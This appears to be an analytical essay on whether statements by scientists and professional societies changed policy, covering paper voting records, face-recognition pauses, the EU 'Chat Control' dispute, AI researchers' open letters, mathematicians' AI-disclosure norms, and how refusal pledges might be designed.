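| 2004 | Touch-screen and similar machines, nearly all paperless, served about 30% of registered voters |
| 2016 | About 82% of votes had a paper record |
| 2020 | About 95% |
| 2024 | About 97% |

The 2004 figure comes from VotersUnite's *Experts outline e-voting security requirements*, and the others are estimates by federal election-security officials. The comparison is rough because the 2004 figure counts registered voters instead of votes. Still, the share of voting done without paper seems to have fallen by about 12 percentage points from 2004 to 2016 and by another 13 from 2016 to 2020.

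The faster change after 2016 had causes other than the resolution. Russian hackers had probed state election systems before that year's election. Congress gave the states $380 million for election security in March 2018 and $425 million in December 2019. Many paperless machines were more than ten years old and due for replacement. In August 2019, after Georgia voters sued over the machines, a federal judge ordered the state to stop using them after that year, but the legislature had already voted to replace them.

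None of this fully explains why the states chose paper. Federal money had paid for many of the paperless machines after 2002, and worried officials could have spent the new money on better-protected paperless machines. But when Congress approved the 2018 grants, the uses it listed included replacing paperless machines with ones that produce a "voter-verified paper record". The scientists had proposed this remedy in almost the same words in their resolution fifteen years earlier.

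States therefore replaced their machines when they did mostly because of the failures and the hackers, though the scientists' argument better explains which machines they bought. The change took a long time. ACM's policy committee was still recommending paper records in 2014, and Congress has never required them.

### Face recognition: the statement came last

On 30 June 2020, ACM's US Technology Policy Committee called for an ["immediate suspension"](S30) of private and government use of face recognition wherever it could foreseeably harm people's human or legal rights.

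 According to ACM (2020), the committee had concluded that the technology too often produced results with clear racial, ethnic and gender bias.

Three large companies limited their sales of face recognition that same month, all before ACM's committee had published anything. Police in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd on 25 May, and protests had spread across the country. New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) describes the order of events. IBM announced on 8 June that it would stop offering face recognition, and Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its Rekognition system two days later. Microsoft followed on 11 June, 19 days before ACM's statement. If there was any influence, the companies more likely encouraged the committee than the other way round.

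In April 2019 dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, had publicly asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Amazon kept selling it for another 14 months, then paused about two weeks after Floyd's death. Published research on racial bias probably did matter, because it gave the companies a reason to single out face recognition from the other products they sold to police.

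ACM's committee was mainly addressing lawmakers, as VentureBeat reported, but lawmakers had also begun to act before its statement. Five days earlier, members of Congress had introduced a bill to halt federal use of face recognition, though it never passed. Boston's city council had already voted for a ban, which the mayor signed at about the time of the statement, according to Biometric Update's *ACM’s U.S. Policy Committee pushes for facial recognition suspension*. The privacy group EPIC (2020) publicised ACM's statement the day it was issued, but was already campaigning on the issue.

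Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using one of its main AI services for face recognition. IBM, however, agreed in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. No one appears to have publicly checked whether Amazon and Microsoft were still keeping to their limits in 2026.

Even with full compliance, police could have got the technology from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC, which never joined the pause. In 2025, US immigration agents began using a phone app that identifies people by their faces.

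### Encryption and the scanning of messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which means the company carrying them cannot give their contents to the police. Cryptographers have argued since the 1990s that any special access for governments would also create an opening for criminals and foreign spies. Eleven of them made this argument in a 1997 report, and the same eleven and four others published a second in July 2015. That October, the Obama administration decided not to seek a law requiring access. The 2015 report may have influenced that decision, but technology companies also strongly opposed such a law.

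The longest recent dispute began in May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material. The proposal, which critics call Chat Control, would let authorities order messaging services to search for such material, even in encrypted messages. To search encrypted messages, a service would have to examine them on the user's phone before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning.

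More than 300 scientists from 32 countries signed an open letter against the proposal in July 2023. The commissioner responsible, Ylva Johansson, published a reply within days but did not agree with the letter. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), two of the organisers, complained that Johansson had answered claims they never made and had ignored their point that offenders could easily evade detection.

### The argument about errors

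The scientists' objection about errors depends on how rare illegal images are. To use invented numbers, suppose people send a billion images a day, of which 10,000 are illegal, and a detector finds 90% of the illegal images but wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand. It would flag 9,000 illegal images and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. A detector that sounds accurate could therefore still overwhelm the police.

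The problem is smaller for known images, which a service can compare with a database, than for new images or attempts to groom a child. But according to Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, the scientists argued in September 2025 that neither known nor new material could be detected accurately enough among hundreds of millions of users.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection objects that the 2023 letter called for an "acceptable" number of errors without specifying one. It points out that societies accept errors from speed cameras and airport scanners. This is a good objection because scientists can estimate how many innocent people a system would flag, but they have no special authority to decide how many are too many.

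The scientists also predicted in 2023 that reliable scanning on users' devices would not be feasible for another 10 to 20 years. This forecast is probably the weakest part of their case, because AI has improved so quickly since then. Their warnings that governments could extend scanning to other content do not depend on the forecast, since a more accurate scanner would be even more useful for surveillance.

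### Why the Council dropped compulsory scanning

By September 2025 more than 500 researchers had signed a new letter. TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors* (2025) reported that 15 EU countries supported the latest draft, six opposed it and six, including Germany, were undecided. Fifteen countries are enough for a majority in the Council, where national governments vote, if they also represent 65% of the EU's population. Germany has almost a fifth of that population, so its vote could decide the outcome.

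Germany refused to support compulsory scanning in October. Its justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, gave a moral and constitutional reason rather than a technical one: "even the worst crimes do not justify surrendering basic civil rights", according to The Record. The messaging service Signal had appealed to Germany to stand firm, and its president had threatened to withdraw the service from the EU market. Breyer credits public protest with halting the proposal in *Citizen Protest Halts Chat Control; Breyer Celebrates Major Victory for Digital Privacy*. The Council cancelled its planned vote because the proposal lacked a majority, and on 26 November it adopted a position without compulsory scanning, as Tsai (2025) noted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

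Governments also had a practical reason to compromise, because the temporary law that let companies scan messages voluntarily was about to expire. In the leaked minutes *LEWP Meeting 12 November 2025* (2025), the country chairing the talks cites this deadline and asks the others to mention only their absolute red lines.

Opponents certainly drew on the scientists' position. EDRi's *EU countries should say no to the CSAR mass surveillance proposal*, a letter from campaign groups, builds on it explicitly. CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics to Oppose EU’s Proposed Child Sexual Abuse* publicised an earlier letter on behalf of Europe's computing societies. The German Informatics Society had issued its own statements in 2022 and 2023, according to *EU Chatkontrolle*, a message on its mailing list.

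But some of those who cited the scientists already agreed with them. In December 2026, for example, the Austrian party FPÖ (2026) announced that a letter from 629 experts had confirmed what its European legislator Petra Steger had been saying for years. Enough minutes from these negotiations have leaked for a researcher to look for signs that the scientists changed a government's position.

### The law in December 2026

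The temporary permission for voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026, and the EU revived it in July, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (2026) reported. It now runs until 3 April 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators have also provisionally agreed to exclude these messages from the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The European Parliament had made this exclusion a condition for discussing detection, and France described it as a concession to the Parliament.

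The most direct cause of the exclusion is therefore that the Parliament held firm. Its position closely resembles the scientists' advice, but privacy regulators and civil-rights groups had asked for much the same thing.

The exclusion is not secure yet. The German Bar Association warned in early December that a proposal from Ireland, which chairs the talks, would remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. This could lead to client-side scanning, as Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament also wants a judge to approve searches of particular suspects, while many governments want companies to still be allowed to scan everyone's unencrypted messages.

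Scientists have intervened again, with 594 signing a letter by 1 December in support of the Parliament's demand for targeted searches, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules will continue until 2028.

### Do technical claims carry further than moral appeals?

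Computing societies are likely to influence legislators more on technical questions than on value judgments. Legislators know less than computer scientists about whether software works, but have no reason to defer to them on how to weigh privacy against catching criminals. Other experts can also test a technical claim, and politicians can accept it without changing their values.

The voting case fits this expectation well, but the scientists also offered an affordable remedy, and most officials already wanted elections that people could trust. On encryption, experts told governments that they could not safely have something they badly wanted. The physicists who studied laser weapons in 1987 were in a similar position, and their technical finding had no clear effect on funding either.

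A claim that a technology is infeasible can also be disproved by someone building it. Two Princeton researchers built a working prototype that could detect known illegal images in encrypted services, after knowledgeable observers had called such a system far from feasible. They then urged Apple not to deploy similar technology, according to MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple* (2021). Their strongest objection was that governments could misuse it. Apple abandoned its plan in December 2022.

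The British government accepted a technical objection to scanning but kept its policy. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require scanning only after judging whether the technology is technically feasible, according to the Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024). The power therefore remains available if the technology improves. ACM's statement on face recognition was open to the same response, because its committee called the technology not yet "sufficiently mature", which is a reason to wait for a better version. People who object to the police tracking them in public would have more reason to worry if the technology worked well.

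Technical claims seem most effective when they come with a remedy that lets officials keep their original goal. Germany's refusal in 2025 suggests that moral and constitutional arguments can matter more when the dispute is about the goal itself.

### The positions nobody has followed up

These cases are well known partly because governments or companies eventually did roughly what the experts wanted. ACM's policy committee has issued many other recommendations that hardly anyone discusses. For example, it published a detailed study of how states should protect the accuracy, privacy and security of their voter-registration databases, but nobody appears to have counted how many states followed its advice.

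A better estimate would start with every position the committee published over several years, including the forgotten ones. A researcher could list each specific request and check whether it had become policy five years later, then do the same for similar requests from groups without a professional society's backing. If 10% of the requests in each set succeeded, ACM's support would have made no visible difference, even though its successes could still be cited as evidence of influence.

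## What the evidence implies for commitments by AI researchers

ACM's policy committee mostly advises legislators, and AI researchers have also tended to address their public statements to others. In four prominent statements since 2023, signers called on companies, governments or the public to act but made no promises about their own work.

### What AI researchers have signed since 2023

| Statement | Signatures | What the signers called for | What followed |
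|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading lab announced a pause |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | More than 350 at launch | The world should treat the risk as a priority | Britain hosted an AI safety summit that November |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | More than 106,000 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No country appears to have adopted one |
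| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | More than 1,000 within a week | People should "reject" the company's attempt to gain power | Anthropic's shares began trading the next day |

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. The pause letter made a specific request with a time limit, but most of its signers had nothing to pause because they were not training a system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A company that was training one risked falling behind its rivals if it paused. Signers had made no promise, so Elon Musk did not break one when he signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

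The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction-risk statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety. Signing did not require them to change their plans. At the British summit, 28 countries later agreed to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI. The statement may have helped bring about that agreement, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had discussed existential threats from AI with the same three executives six days before it came out.

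The Center for AI Safety also organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that self-improvement here means AI systems building better ones. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who had organised the boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, signed the statement. Unlike that boycott, the 2026 statement did not commit its signers to anything, so they could still use Anthropic's models, buy its shares or work there.

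*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share offering raised more than $81 billion. This is weak evidence that the statement failed, because large investors place their orders before trading begins, and the statement came out only a day before trading began. The statement might have more effect on recruitment, since signers also accuse Anthropic of using its safety reputation to attract employees. Anthropic could compare how often people accepted its job offers before and after 18 November, although the share offering would affect those decisions too.

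### Mathematicians and disclosure

Mathematicians made more specific requests in 2026, as AI systems began to solve major open problems. About 60 people had discussed automated mathematics at a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a smaller group then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They published it on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. According to Leiden University, *Nature* also endorsed it (*Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science*). It had 4,443 signatures by late July (Leiden Declaration, *Signatories*).

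The declaration has 11 recommendations for individual mathematicians. Some are vague, such as evaluating the ethical consequences of their research and withdrawing from harmful work if necessary. The most concrete is to include a section in each paper that discloses the use of AI and other automated tools, and any reader can see whether a paper has one.

The share of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

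The declaration came out during this rise, but AI was also becoming much more useful to mathematicians. If AI use rose from 8% of papers to 50%, and half of the papers using AI disclosed it both before and after, disclosure would rise from 4% of papers to 25% without anyone becoming more open.

The November figure does show that mathematicians are fairly open about AI. Even if every new paper involved AI, about half of the authors who used it must have disclosed it. Journal authors in He and Bu's study, which covered all fields up to mid-2025, hardly ever did. The two measures differ, and attitudes may have changed everywhere since then, but the gap is very large. The mathematicians disclosed AI use in preprints, which don't need a journal editor's approval. Their disclosure therefore looks more like a norm than obedience to a rule, although some may have been preparing to submit to journals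 that require it.

One mathematician has personally tried to strengthen the norm of disclosing AI use. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking whether every new preprint in two areas of mathematics during one week in September had an AI statement. De Bie also planned to write politely to some authors about their responsibility to report their methods. A larger study could send such messages to a random half of authors and compare how often each half disclosed AI use in later papers.

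Journals do not yet have a common rule for disclosing AI use. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter on AI in science, reported in late October that mathematicians had reached no consensus on credit or disclosure. The next day, *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argued that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed disclosure statements. The essay includes such a statement, which names the AI model and lists its tasks, such as searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography.

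### Did OpenAI change course?

Twenty-five Fields Medalists declared on 11 September that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calls for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society but proposes no rules. It had nearly 8,000 endorsements by 22 September, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026).

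OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members take no payment from AI companies, and the companies are free to ignore their advice. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company wanted advice on how to release the results.

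AGMAI collected more than 600 responses from mathematicians and published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. OpenAI released its results a week later and described its approach in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Said it was important to continue |
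| Put results in a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Provide computer-checkable proofs where possible | Did so for many results and promised more |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it attempted |
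| Fund work to understand the results, and let non-profits allocate the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI said it had drawn on the recommendations, and it reported how many problems its model attempted, which companies seldom have a commercial reason to do. This is fairly good evidence that mathematicians changed how OpenAI published its results. The medallists probably deserve some of the credit, since Hairer writes that OpenAI's response to their declaration was the original impetus for the group. But OpenAI mostly accepted advice that let it continue, and rejected the request to stop.

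Soon afterwards, OpenAI pledged $5m to the Simons Foundation, an established non-profit, as Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported on 16 October. This is roughly the kind of arrangement AGMAI had recommended.

On 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that OpenAI had released more than 700 files at once and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (*Statements*, 2026). Nobody appears to have counted how many did, but a boycott is hard to sustain when the people asked to join it are interested in the results. According to Torres, other mathematicians had set up a shared repository by 24 October to improve OpenAI's papers, which had incomplete citations and unclear proofs. AGMAI had said that AI labs should do as much of this work themselves as they could.

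### How many people would have to refuse?

Mathematicians could influence how OpenAI published its results, but a pledge to stop a project won't work if the project can replace the people who refuse. Suppose a project needs 50 people and 400 are qualified. If 75% of them pledge to refuse and 80% of the signers keep their word, 240 people refuse. The other 160 might take part, including 100 who never signed and 60 who broke the pledge. Even if all 400 signed and 80% kept their word, the remaining 80 could fill every position.

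For fewer than 50 of the 400 people to remain, at least 351, or about 88%, must refuse. Even if all 400 signed, they would have to keep their promise much more reliably than the Elsevier boycotters did. Of the boycotters known to have published, 38% broke theirs.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because many of the remaining 160 would already have work they liked or be unwilling to move. If only a quarter were available, the project would have 40 people and be 10 short. It could raise salaries or train more people, but this would take money and time, so a pledge can delay a project even if it cannot stop it.

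Automation makes it easier to replace researchers who refuse. If AI systems did enough of the research to cut the staff needed from 50 to 20, at least 381 of the 400 people, or 95%, would have to refuse. Researchers who want to restrain self-improving AI would therefore have more bargaining power if they acted early, before the technology improves.

Researchers who refuse to work on a project have more influence if it needs rare skills. Suppose at least 5 of its 50 staff must have trained a very large model before, and only 20 people have. Sixteen refusals from that group would stop the project, although 240 refusals from the whole field would not. The few biologists who signed the call for a pause before the Asilomar conference had similar power because few laboratories could do the work.

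### A promise that waits for others

Even people whose skills are rare may hesitate to refuse if they expect to do so alone. A conditional pledge deals with this by taking effect only when enough people have signed. Treaties often work this way. For example, the Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of emissions had joined.

Suppose ten researchers could work on a project. A researcher who refuses loses 10 units, for instance in pay. If at least six refuse, the project stops and each of the ten gains 30 units, including those who did not refuse. A conditional pledge binds its signers only once six people have signed. The table shows what one researcher gains or loses, assuming everyone keeps their word.

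| How many of the other nine join in | Refuse without a conditional pledge | Sign the conditional pledge | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly five | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Six or more | 20 | 20 | 30 |

A researcher who refuses without the conditional pledge loses 10 if too few others refuse, whereas one who signs it loses nothing until enough others have signed for it to succeed. A company that pauses alone also faces the problem shown in the top row. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of weakening its safety policy in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. A promise to pause if its main rivals did would have carried less commercial risk.

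Even with the pledge, researchers are tempted to let others refuse. A researcher who expects six others to sign gains 30 by staying out and 20 by joining. If all ten think this way, nobody signs and the project goes ahead.

Requiring all ten signatures would remove the temptation to benefit without signing, because nobody would gain anything unless everyone signed. But then one person could block the pledge, as a single country can block a treaty in the CCW. A threshold of eight might be a reasonable compromise. Two people could still benefit without signing, but their refusal wouldn't block the pledge.

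A higher threshold also allows for broken promises. If six people sign and each has an 80% chance of keeping the pledge, the chance that all six do is 26%. If eight sign, the chance that at least six keep it is about 80%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but one person's breach might encourage others, so the risk of failure could be higher.

Organisers could also keep the names secret until enough people had signed, so that a junior researcher would not risk annoying an employer over a pledge that never took effect. But the organisers would have to be trustworthy, and signers would not know whether respected colleagues had joined.

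### Designing a pledge that someone could test

Evidence from boycotts, journals and conferences suggests six features that might make a pledge more effective. Organisers could test them by varying one at a time.

| Feature | An example in AI | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A specific act | Refuse to help train a large model unless its developer will publish an outside safety evaluation | Offer some researchers this text and others a general promise to act responsibly, then compare their later work |
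| Visible compliance | Report each year which projects the signer joined | Publish the reports of a random half of signers |
| A threshold | The promise binds after 350 of 400 people have signed | Offer conditional and unconditional versions to different groups and count the signatures |
| A substitute | Funders offer research posts to people who leave | If there are too few posts, allocate them by lottery and compare the applicants |
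| A body that controls entry | Conferences require the evaluation for papers about the model | Introduce the rule at one of two similar conferences first |
| An expiry date | The promise ends after one year unless signers renew it | Offer one-year and three-year versions at random |

Compliance would be easiest to check for work that leads to a published paper. Software has also reduced the effort such checks take since Heyman and colleagues studied the Elsevier boycott. Torres describes an automated audit that examined half a million papers and found more than 10,000 violations of conflict-of-interest rules in peer review. Work inside companies is much harder to observe. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, so an organiser might have to accept their word or ask a trusted outsider to check.

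Universities can help provide substitutes because they decide which work earns a job or a promotion. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 for a summit on this kind of question. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests changes to reviewing and hiring that departments could adopt immediately, and recommends more support for students and early-career researchers. Similar changes in AI could help someone who left a company to study safety.

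A pledge with an expiry date is easier to keep, but signers can also just wait for it to end. During a six-month pause in training, a company could buy chips, prepare its data and start a larger training run the day the pause ended. A short pause is useful mainly if somebody uses the time to write a rule or run an evaluation, so signers should say what has to happen before the pledge expires.

### Objections

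Competition law limits what rivals may agree to do, even for a good cause. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers once barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that such bidding would lead to unsafe work, but the US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. AI companies that agreed among themselves to delay products could face a similar case. Individual researchers who promise to avoid certain work are probably at less risk, although a society that punished members for taking a job might not be. Governments could reduce the legal risk by authorising or ordering a joint pause.

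Rules about research can also restrict academic freedom. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) make freedom of research and teaching the first of their nine principles and warn that blanket bans could push AI use into less open settings or other research communities. ICML's experience supports part of this warning, since many reviewers secretly used AI despite the ban. Requiring researchers to disclose their methods threatens academic freedom less than banning a subject, because they can comply and still publish. But if all the leading conferences refused papers on a topic, a researcher who disagreed would have few alternatives.

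Large AI companies might gain influence over the bodies trying to restrain them. Anthropic and OpenAI are giving money, computing power and AI tools to a $15 million programme run by the Simons Foundation, and Torres notes that the programme also supports work on standards for those tools. Hairer argues that refusing to talk to OpenAI would have given the company an easy publicity victory. Jerome Buzzi replied in a comment that AI companies could easily have hired mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards. Buzzi has a point, but employees would have found it harder than AGMAI did to publicly tell OpenAI to stop.

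Strict independence also has a drawback, because it can exclude people with direct experience of working with AI companies. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the danger AI poses to humanity. *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies, which makes the letter harder to dismiss as industry publicity. Yet Green (2026) reports in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because of earlier collaborations with the industry.

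Rivals abroad make it easier to replace people who sign. If another 100 qualified people live in a country where nobody signs, they could staff the 50-person project twice over, even if all 400 people at home kept the pledge. A threshold could require signatures from both countries, but signers would struggle to verify what a foreign laboratory was doing in secret. This objection is much weaker against disclosure, because a mathematician who reports using AI gives a foreign competitor little advantage.

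Disagreement about the risk may be the hardest problem. If only 60 of the 400 qualified people think the project is a good idea, they can staff it without anyone breaking a promise. The conditional pledge does not help, because it works only for people who want the project to stop. Such disagreement can also go unnoticed in large coalitions. People who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up both signed the statement on Anthropic, but they would probably struggle to agree on one promise about their own work.

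Mathematicians also disagree about the Fields medallists' letter. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well" in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Gowers, whose blog post led to the Elsevier boycott, declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but objects to treating problem-solving as only a means to understanding.

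Yet Gowers joined Hairer, one of the 25 medallists, in AGMAI, and both helped produce a detailed list of recommendations. People who disagree about the purpose of mathematics can still agree that a published proof should cite earlier work. AI researchers may also find it easier to agree on specific practices, such as publishing safety evaluations, than on how dangerous AI is.

### Preparing for later rules

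One defence of statements without penalties is that they can supply the wording for later rules, as the Leiden Declaration illustrates. The declaration proposes a heading for the disclosure section, "Tool and computational resource disclosure", and asks mathematical societies to take the lead on publishing policies. A journal could make that section compulsory without designing one. It could also expect less resistance from authors, since about half of new papers already disclose AI use.

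This argument is plausible, but a statement can also delay a rule. A company that accepts some of a group's advice can present itself as responsible, and officials may then see less need for regulation. Researchers should not credit the declaration with every later disclosure rule, because many journals already had policies before 2026. Shared wording would be better evidence of its influence. If mathematics journals start requiring a section with the declaration's unusual heading, researchers could record when each journal did so and ask its editors where they got the idea.
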